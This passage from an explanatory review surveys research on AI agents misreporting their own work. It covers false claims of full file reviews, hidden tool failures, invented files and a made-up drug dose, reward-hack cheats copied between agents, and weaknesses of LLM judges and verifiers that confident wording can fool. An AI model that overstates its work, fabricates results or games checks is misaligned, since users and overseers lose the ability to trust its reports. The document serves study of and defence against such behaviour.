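Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each folder. The billing service stored full payment-card numbers, for instance, and the infrastructure configuration had a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. The share of defects that agents missed varied with what they had read and what they reported:

| Review | Defects missed |
|---|---|
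| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap left out | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed as full | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it and 2% of the time when they hadn't, so the extra misses came from unread lines rather than from the false claim. The agents that admitted their review was incomplete did the worst reviews, but their users knew the rest still needed checking.

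More thorough reading reduced the number of misleading reports without making incomplete reviews more honest. In a separate experiment, six models had to do the reviews either alone or with subagents, additional agents that each take a share of the work. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of those that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. Users therefore received about 276 misleading reports from agents working alone and 183 from agents with subagents, so a user would prefer the second group.

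These rates come from demanding reviews. Smaller and simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so Smyth and colleagues used larger ones and spread the evidence for defects across files. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### False claims in real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues studied agents' reports on ordinary coding work. They randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions whose developers agreed to share their logs, and took one report from each. One researcher checked the claims in 435 work reports against the records of what the agent had done, and another verified the result. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported, and 100 of those reports had two or more such claims.

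The share of claims that are unfaithful is lower than the share of reports that contain one. Yang and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector to find unfaithful claims, and its accuracy figures imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims used to test it were unfaithful. An average report makes nearly six claims, so if the unfaithful ones were spread at random, well over half of the reports would contain at least one. The actual share was much lower, so unfaithful claims tend to cluster in the same reports.

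To find out what kinds of false claim agents make, Yang and colleagues used a different set of cases, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 claims into four categories, with a few claims in more than one:

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent wrote "Done" after 225 tests passed, but had sent the change to the wrong repository |
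| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent counted 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent said a fix was in a pull request that had merged before the fix existed |

Tests and false claims often appeared together. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode because the program hung when it started. It tested the plugin on its own, with a stand-in for the rest of OpenCode, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that OpenCode should now start normally. The user tried it straight away, and it still hung. The test had passed, but it supported only the narrower claim that the plugin could start by itself. (The unused libraries that agents had reported as complete were a similar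 case.)

Overstated success probably dominates the admitted cases partly because of how the cases were selected. Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 examples that other researchers had labelled as agents misreporting the status of their work, which favours claims about success. They then kept only those in which the user had noticed a problem and the agent had admitted it. A user who tries a broken feature quickly sees that it doesn't work, and can paste in an error message that is hard for the agent to dispute. Few users would test whether an agent had correctly explained the cause of a bug, or check its log to see which files it had opened.

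So the 69.3% describes the false claims that people catch. The same category may also be the largest among all false claims, but the admitted cases can't establish that, and Yang and colleagues warn that the selection may have altered the proportions.

### Why the published rates differ so much

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from SWE-chat and a second public source. An LLM found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done, and 22.58% of these involved an inaccurate account of the agent's own work.

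A third estimate comes from Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI systems. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used an LLM judge to look for overselling, where an agent presents its work as more complete or better tested than the record supports. The judge reviewed 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own work. Among the sessions it scored for overselling, it found severe cases in 1.8% of those from SWE-chat and 0.1% of those from Transluce.

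| Source | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 435 work reports | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Objections that involved a false account of the work | 16,118 episodes | 22.58% |
| Zhang | Sessions with severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

The gap between 37% and 1.8% comes mostly from the threshold. Zhang's 1.8% includes only severe cases, meaning those that had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into use, or in which the agent's conduct was flagrant. With the same threshold, Zhang's rate should have been higher than Yang and colleagues', because Zhang judged whole sessions, which gives an agent more chances to oversell, while Yang and colleagues checked one report per session.

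The judge's instructions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* include one example of borderline overselling and one severe case. In the borderline example, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. This counts as borderline because the agent had written the link itself and the user could easily check it. In the severe case, an agent had to ask a user 16 questions about a product, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow.

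The 22.58% has a different denominator, the problems that developers raised, so it would rise if agents wrote better code but misreported their work just as often. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes of misreporting in 20,574 sessions, so at most 18% of sessions contained one. It leaves out false reports that developers never noticed and problems they fixed without saying so.

The same difficulty affects comparisons within the data. False accounts made up 26.7% of episodes when developers used a command line and 20.4% when they used a code editor. But editor users objected more than twice as often per message overall, so their rate of objecting to false accounts was also higher, at roughly twice that of command-line users. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the interface.

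Tang and colleagues also found that between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of developers' objections, while the share about faulty code fell. They suggest that training may reward correct code, which tests can measure, more effectively than honest reporting. This is what we would expect if verifiability is a property of individual claims. However, the evidence is weak. Objections became less frequent overall, so false reports may not have become more common. The rise also wasn't statistically significant among editor users or command-line users when each group was analyzed separately.

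### When a tool fails or a file is missing

In most of these sessions, the agent could have done what it claimed. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses tasks that the agent can't complete. The paper takes the term "upward deception" from research on employees who hide bad news from their managers, and applies it to any false claim of success, whatever the agent intended.

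Eleven models, all of which newer ones have since replaced, attempted 200 tasks with five kinds of obstacle. The table gives the average share of runs in which the agent hid the problem:

| Obstacle | Hid the problem | Also made up the file |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 63% | |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | 76% | |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 54% | |
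| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72% | 22% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | 61% | 45% |

In the third row, the agent answered from the similar file without saying it had switched files. In the last column, it wrote a file, saved it under the requested name and gave no hint that the contents were invented. Some of the invented files were medical records and policy reports.

The required answer format affected how often agents hid failures. Many tasks required a choice from a list or a reply in a fixed format, which left no natural place to say that the file wouldn't open. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of hidden failures on the first two kinds of task fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. Some apparent deception may therefore come from agents following format instructions too rigidly. Developers who want honest reports from a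 structured form should include a field for failure.

GPT-5 hid the problem in 63% of the runs where the reading tool was broken, but in none of those where the file didn't exist. Guo and colleagues attribute the good result to training OpenAI designed to reduce deception. Smyth and colleagues say this training gave models impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Apparently, an agent can learn to admit that a task is impossible and still not disclose that it left a possible task unfinished.

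### Error or dishonesty

Some of these false claims look like honest mistakes, where the agent could believe its own report. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to approve a single proof that contained a faulty step. In the runs that approved it, the model restated the step in its correct form, as though it had recognised a familiar argument and stopped checking the text. It also said that every step had a justification, when the faulty one had none.

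Agents also report failures more readily when they are hard to miss. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence*, a small experiment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, had agents do tasks on a website. In 160 undisturbed runs, the agents never reported a problem, even when they had undone their own work. But when the experimenter cut off the session partway through and the login page came back, the model Mistral Small honestly reported this in 18 of 20 runs. Guo and colleagues similarly found that agents hid the problem less often when a tool broke and returned an error message than when a file lacked the answer.

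Honest mistakes can't explain every false report, such as that of an agent that opened only one of 240 files. Honest miscounting should be more common among agents that had read nearly all of the material, but agents that had read less than a tenth of it claimed a full review about as often. In one of the tasks by Guo and colleagues, the agent's search for a drug dose returned "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave the user a specific dose.

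Instructions provide better evidence because they can change what an agent reports without giving it new facts. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report any problems, rates of hidden failure fell from 64% to 25%, from 83% to 50% and from 78% to 30%. The tools and files were as broken as before. So in many of the original runs the agent probably had enough information to report the failure and didn't, although the instruction may also have made it pay more attention to the error messages.

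That still doesn't show an intention to deceive. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses three possible explanations for false claims of completion: a real misaligned tendency, a crude rule of thumb, or a mistaken attempt to do what the user wants. It's often impossible to tell from the record of a session which explanation is right. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine a cause in about 48% of the episodes of inaccurate self-reporting.

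Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations based on training, neither of which they tested. The first, from Greenblatt, is that graders rewarded work that merely looked finished. The second is that the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did what they said they had done. An agent that said "I read every file" had read every file, so training never taught it to stop saying this when the reading became long and tedious and it skipped some. The first explanation calls for graders that inspect the agent's log. The second calls for training on tasks tedious enough that agents skip steps, which only helps if the grader can tell when they do.

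In everyday coding, agents probably overstate their work often but rarely invent claims outright. Zhang's judge was instructed to excuse an agent that misread a real signal, such as a test log, but to treat a claim with no source as fabrication. Few sessions contained fabrication, while more than a third of the reports that Yang and colleagues sampled had some unfaithful claim. In many of their cases, the agent had made a real edit or passed a real test, then claimed something broader. The 1.8% figure could be too low, because the judge needed strong evidence in the transcript and found omissions harder to detect than false statements. Omissions made up about a third of the misleading reports in OverclaimBench, where a program could identify exactly which files the agent had never opened.

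## Deciding how far to trust an agent's report

An agent's report works as an oracle, because users read it to decide whether the work is correct. Its wrong-pass rate, a, is the share of failed tasks that the agent reports as successes, and its wrong-fail rate, b, is the share of successes that it reports as failures. An agent that claims success every time has a = 1 and b = 0, so the share of its claims that are true equals its success rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example from 1,750 runs of four models. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved the problem in only 44% of them.

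### Why claim precision doesn't carry over

Because claim precision depends on both the agent's success rate and its reporting habits, it changes with the domain. Advani's counts for customer service allow a rough comparison, if the agents claimed every success and the ambiguous closing messages made no claim:

| Domain | Successes | False successes | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 3,608 | 15 | 99.6% |
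| Airline | 1,404 | about 177 | about 89% |
| Retail | 3,134 | about 424 | about 88% |

A company that tested these agents only on telecom tasks would expect one false claim in about 240, but it would get one in nine with airline customers.

Changing the model can matter as much. Suppose two agents both succeed at 80% of their tasks and report every success. One also reports success on 13% of its failures and the other on 79%, the lowest and highest rates among Advani's models. Then 97% of the first agent's success claims are true, compared with 84% of the second's.

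To measure claim precision, a deployer has to check a random sample of claims by some more reliable means. If 180 of 200 sampled claims are true, the precision across all the agent's claims is probably between 85% and 93%. The deployer needs a new sample whenever the model, its software or the mix of tasks changes. Repeated sampling is practical where a script can check the claims, but much less so where an expert has to spend an hour on each one.

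### What an independent check adds

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, does 80% of them correctly and claims success on all of them. An independent check with a = 0.10 and b = 0.05 then examines the results:

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 760 | 40 |
| Incorrect work | 20 | 180 |

The check accepts 780 results, of which 97.4% are correct. It reduces the number of wrong results the user receives from 200 to 20. It also rejects 220 results, of which 40 were correct, so throwing away everything it rejects would waste some good work.

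Like any check, this one is less reassuring on harder tasks. If the agent succeeded 30% of the time, only 80% of the accepted work would be correct.

These figures also assume that the check misses the agent's mistakes no more often than anyone else's. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why this can fail. Let e be the chance that the agent gets a particular task wrong, and m the chance that the check would miss the error. Both vary from task to task. The share of tasks with an undetected error is then

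average e × average m + covariance of e and m

The covariance is positive when the agent and the checker tend to make mistakes on the same tasks, which is likely if both are language models trained on much the same text.

Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors from an independent source. If the checker in the example misses 10% of planted errors but 30% of the agent's, the ratio is 3, and 60 wrong results get through instead of 20. Only 92.7% of the accepted work is then correct. A deployer who had tested the checker only on planted errors would expect 97.4%.

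### Judges that read the transcript

The usual way to monitor agents at scale is to have an LLM judge read each run. Advani tested five judge models with five prompts on about 300 customer service runs.

The results use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a judge gives every run a suspicion score, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false success has a higher score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUROC of 1.

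The highest score any judge reached was 0.640, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving that model the benchmark's specification of the task didn't help (0.632). The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, reached at most 0.573 and 0.554. Newer models have since replaced all five, and Advani didn't test them.

Much simpler programs did better, scoring about 0.83 on tasks not in their training examples. They counted the words and word pairs in each run and learned from labelled examples which ones were associated with false success.

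Confident wording seems to explain part of the judges' trouble. Agents write "your refund has been processed" after both real and false successes, so the phrase hardly helps to separate them, but the judges gave it a lot of weight. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the judges consistently rated the honest failures as more likely to have failed, although every run in both groups had failed. But removing the closing message raised some judges' scores only slightly and lowered DeepSeek-R1's, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

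The trained detectors are useful for choosing which runs a person should check. At the rates Advani reports, 1,000 claimed successes would include about 70 false ones. Flagging the 100 most suspicious runs would catch about 50 of the false claims, along with 50 real successes. About 98% of the 900 unflagged claims would be true, compared with 93% of the original 1,000.

Advani also reports that the detector found 72% of false successes at this flagging rate, while the best judge found only 13%. That comparison exaggerates the gap. The published precision and recall imply that about 45% of the judge's test runs were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs could have found only about 22% of them. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is a better comparison.

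The detector's score of 0.95 on AppWorld, the personal-app benchmark, is less useful than it looks. The detector was scored only on failed runs, where it separated false claims of success from admissions of failure. A user can already tell these apart by reading the agent's reported status.

Such a detector also needs training examples from each domain to work well. One that Advani trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83. A confident style also easily misleads both detectors and judges. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in that style, about 20% to 25% of the verdicts flipped.

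### Comparing each claim with the record

FaithDetector, the program that Yang and colleagues built for coding agents, splits an agent's report into separate claims and looks for support for each one in the record of what the agent did before writing the report. This is a narrower task than deciding whether the agent succeeded, which FaithDetector doesn't try to do. It runs on GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the kinds of false claim that the researchers had found in earlier sessions.

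In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down. The saved code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the claim, but GPT-6 Astra missed it when the researchers simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple question. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for spotting unfaithful claims and for recognising faithful ones. FaithDetector missed 13% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of faithful ones. The simple question missed 40% of unfaithful claims.

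If 200 of 1,000 claims were unfaithful, about the proportion in this test, FaithDetector would catch 174 of them and wrongly flag 18 faithful ones. Nearly 97% of the claims it passed would have support in the record.

This looks hard to square with Advani's judges, which were barely better than guessing. But the two studies measured different things:

| | Advani's judges | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
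| Work | Simulated customer service | Real coding sessions |
| What gets a verdict | A whole run | A single claim |
| What makes it false | The final database differs from the correct one | The record contradicts the claim or doesn't support it |
| Model | Five older models | GPT-6 Astra |
| Best score | AUROC of 0.64 | Macro-F1 of 93% |

The scores aren't comparable, since AUROC measures ranking and macro-F1 measures yes-or-no verdicts. GPT-6 Astra did fairly well even with the simple question, so the stronger model probably accounts for some of the difference.

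The definition of a false claim probably matters more. Suppose an airline's rules require an agent to book a customer on the noon flight, but it books the evening flight and reports, "Your new flight has been booked." Advani counts this as a false success because the database shows the wrong flight. FaithDetector would find the booking in the record and accept the claim. A judge would have to know the airline's rules and apply them correctly to catch the error, which is close to doing the task again.

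FaithDetector also had an advantage because the annotators used the same records as the detector to judge whether a claim was faithful, so the detector had all the information it needed to reach the right answer. Yang and colleagues warn that the annotations and the detector may share errors.

Having a frontier model read the full record of every session costs money, but so does finding a false claim late. When users challenged a false claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

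### Tests from someone who didn't do the work

A record can show that an agent ran its tests but not whether they were good enough. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested whether a separate verifier writes better tests than the builder. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small services from specifications, along with its own tests: one service for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. Verifiers that had never seen the builder's conversation or tests then wrote their own tests. Some worked from the specification before seeing any code, so the code couldn't influence what they expected it to do.

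The researchers ran every set of tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults, five times over:

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Separate verifier, specification only | 90.6% |
| Separate verifier, specification and code | 93.7% |
| Separate verifier, specification first and code later | 95.4% |
| The same two steps with GPT-5.5 as verifier | 85.1% |

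Sion and April registered two hypotheses before the main runs. The first was that the two-step verifier would catch more faults than the builder's tests. It did better on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on 34, a result that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.006). The second was that using another company's model would make a difference. That model, GPT-5.5, did worse on 13 faults and better on none. The study tested only one pair of models, so the effect of a different provider can't be separated from that of a weaker tester.

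One fault involved repeated payments. A payment request carries a key so that the service can recognise a retry and not charge the customer twice. The specification tied this key to the user, but the faulty version tied it to the login session, so a customer who logged in again and retried could pay twice. The builder's code handled this correctly, but the builder's tests didn't cover it, so someone could have broken the feature later and still seen every test pass.

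The results support using a separate verifier more clearly than they support hiding the code from it. The verifier that saw the code from the start caught slightly more faults than the one that never saw it. But verifiers that started from the specification were useful in another way, since they raised at least one question about an unclear requirement in 91% of runs.

Independent tests would also have blocked good work. Every program the builder delivered was correct, yet blocking every program that failed a test would have stopped 14 of the 15 programs checked by the two-step verifier. Most of the failures came from a bug in the researchers' software, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed. With the bug fixed, 8 of the 15 would still have been stopped. Only about 1% to 2% of the verifiers' tests were themselves wrong, but a program has to pass all of them. If each of 100 tests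 has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is.

Because the builder made no errors of its own, the study doesn't show how many real errors a verifier would catch. Verification added 67,000 to 126,000 tokens per program and produced false alarms that someone had to deal with.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically writes checking programs for many kinds of task. It works from the task and its starting environment, without seeing a solution or any agent's attempt. The system's instructions put the final state first among the evidence. If that state can settle a requirement, the program must go by it, whatever the agent's messages say. If no available evidence can settle a requirement, the program must declare it unchecked.

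In one customer service task, the agent was supposed to verify the customer's identity. A checker from an ordinary coding agent accepted a date of birth in the conversation as proof. The Veritas checker rejected the run because the database had no record of an identity check.

The researchers compared the verdicts with those of the benchmarks' official checks, using a measure called kappa. It is 0 when two sets of verdicts agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. With the same model throughout, Veritas scored higher than seven ordinary coding agents on all four benchmarks where running a program decides the result:

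| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of the seven others |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service (tau2-bench) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Scientific computing (TB-Science) | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 0.47 | 0.39 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps may not be reliable. The generated checkers mostly erred by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are correct by definition. If the check in the 1,000-task example had that wrong-fail rate (b = 0.55) and still accepted 10% of wrong work, it would accept 380 results. Users could trust those, since about 95% would be correct, but the check would also reject 440 of the agent's 800 correct results.

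### Reading the changed state back

A simpler independent check is to read the result back from the system after the agent says it has finished. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to an agent that carries out long desktop tasks. The checker gets the user's request and access to the machine, but not the agent's account of its work. In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The downloaded file contained all 14, but the checker opened the calendar's storage and found only 8.

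This kind of check is good at finding missing, unsaved or misplaced results, but it did poorly overall. It approved 28 of the 29 fully successful runs that reached it, but also 68 of the 76 others. Fully successful runs made up about 28% of the runs that reached the check and 29% of those it approved. This comparison slightly understates the check's value, because six runs that it first rejected went on to succeed.

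Most of the errors the checker approved were wrong values in the right place. To catch them, it had to work out the correct value itself, but it read the same sources as the agent, interpreted them the same way and often reached the same wrong answer. This is the correlated failure that Ghanem describes, and it happened even though the checker never saw the agent's reasoning.

Reading back the state gives little evidence about whether the rest of the report is true. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips before it had permission, and the tool blocked the delivery. One agent acknowledged the error, but the other told the user it had delivered the clips. Both later got permission and delivered the clips to an approved place, so both received full marks on the state check.

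When an agent works through a graphical interface, the screen may be the only thing available to check its report against. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a separate verifier that takes fresh screenshots and looks for visible evidence of the requested change. It also checks that specified fields the agent should have left alone still show the same values. This second check can catch side effects only in the listed fields, and only if they appear on the screen.

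### How false records mislead other agents

Agents, like people, rely on reports. An agent that takes over a long task reads the record of earlier work, and an error in that record can change what it does.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured this on 65 kinds of AppWorld task. They paused an agent just after it had changed a database. They then varied whether the change was really there and whether the record said it had succeeded. Another agent took over, running on GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives the share of tasks it completed:

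| | Record says it succeeded | Record says it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Change is missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change is present | 49% | 38% |

A false record of success cut the completion rate from 45% to 28%, presumably because the new agent often had no reason to redo the step. A true record of success raised it from 38% to 49%. False records of failure led Claude to repeat steps that had already worked, which would charge a customer twice if the step were a payment. In tasks where the step had added a database entry, Claude added it again in 51% of runs after a false record of failure, compared with 4% when the record was correct.

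A second experiment tested ways to correct a record after an agent had saved a wrong value. Adding a note that identified the error and gave the right value raised the next agent's accuracy on the remaining items from 51% to 66%. Rewriting the history to show that the agent had saved the right value, while leaving the wrong one in the system, lowered accuracy from 50% to 44%. Software that tidies up an agent's history to save space could create the same mismatch between the history and the system.

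The researchers planted the false AppWorld records, so the study doesn't show how often such records arise there. They also altered the system's confirmation messages rather than the agents' reports, and an agent might trust another agent's summary less than a system message. In the second experiment, the helpful note contained the right answer, which a real system often wouldn't have.

A false verdict can spread in a similar way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, teams of coding agents shared a record of submitted work. One test was faulty, and agents could pass it only by breaking an explicit rule. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

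Labeling a cheat as accepted made agents more likely to copy it, but removing the label didn't stop the copying. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats copied them, because agents could learn how to pass even from a rejected cheat.

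Timing mattered too. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% if it had already marked the cheat as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with no verdicts, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. The tasks were also unusual because no correct solution could pass. In ordinary work a correct solution usually can, so copying the cheat might be rarer.

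The study recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. It also suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings on cleaned histories, because a rejected submission changes nothing outside the record, so deleting it hides no damage. A wrong database entry, by contrast, remains in the database even if someone deletes the mention of it.

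### Where no good oracle exists

For some tasks, a deployer has no script to check the work, no specification precise enough to test against, and no reliable judge. Four measures can still make the agent's reports more useful.

**Adding instrumentation.** A developer can give the checker a way to read results that were previously visible only on screen. For the autosave task, a read-only command that prints the saved setting would be enough. Someone has to build and maintain such commands for each application, and the checking software can be wrong, as Sion and April found. Some tasks still can't be checked this way, because saved data doesn't show whether a page layout looks right. Running costs may fall, though. *StateAct*, which mostly works through files and code, cost about $8 per task, compared with $72 for the same model working from screenshots.

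**Requiring evidence for each claim.** Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should include the version it describes, the conditions of the check and the record that supports the claim. In one of their cases, an agent wrote "All clean" after running a program that looks for formatting errors. The output it had kept showed only that the program had checked 236 files and fixed none, and a later check found an error. If that output had appeared next to the claim, a reader could have seen that it didn't fully support it. Including evidence makes reports take longer to read, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves readers' decisions. The evidence should also link to a log that the agent can't edit, since an agent could make up the output as well as the result.

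**Allowing "not verified" as an answer.** Sion and April propose a release report that marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. Xiao and colleagues also treat "inconclusive" as a proper verdict when they test for honesty. The drawback is that the agent finishes less work on its own. Suppose an agent does 800 of 1,000 tasks correctly. If it claims success on all of them, 80% of its claims are true. If it claims success on only 700, of which 665 are correct, and marks the rest as not verified, 95% of its claims are true, but somebody has to check the other 300 results, 135 of which are correct. An agent could make only true claims by claiming almost nothing, so a deployer has to track how often it claims success as well as how often those claims are true.

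**Directing human review.** People can't check everything, and Xiao and colleagues suggest prioritizing claims with serious consequences. Suppose a review costs $10 and catches 90% of errors. If 20% of the claims are wrong, as in the 1,000-task example before any check, review is worthwhile when an undetected error would cost more than about $56. Among the 780 results that the independent check accepted, only 2.6% are wrong, so the threshold rises to about $430. Reviewers should therefore look at rejected and unverified work, and at accepted work where a mistake would be expensive. They should also check a small random sample of the rest, because otherwise nobody would notice if the error rate rose.

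Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer provides an independent check. For the claims that matter most, the reviewer should therefore inspect the work before reading the agent's report. This takes longer because the reviewer can't use the report as a guide to what changed.
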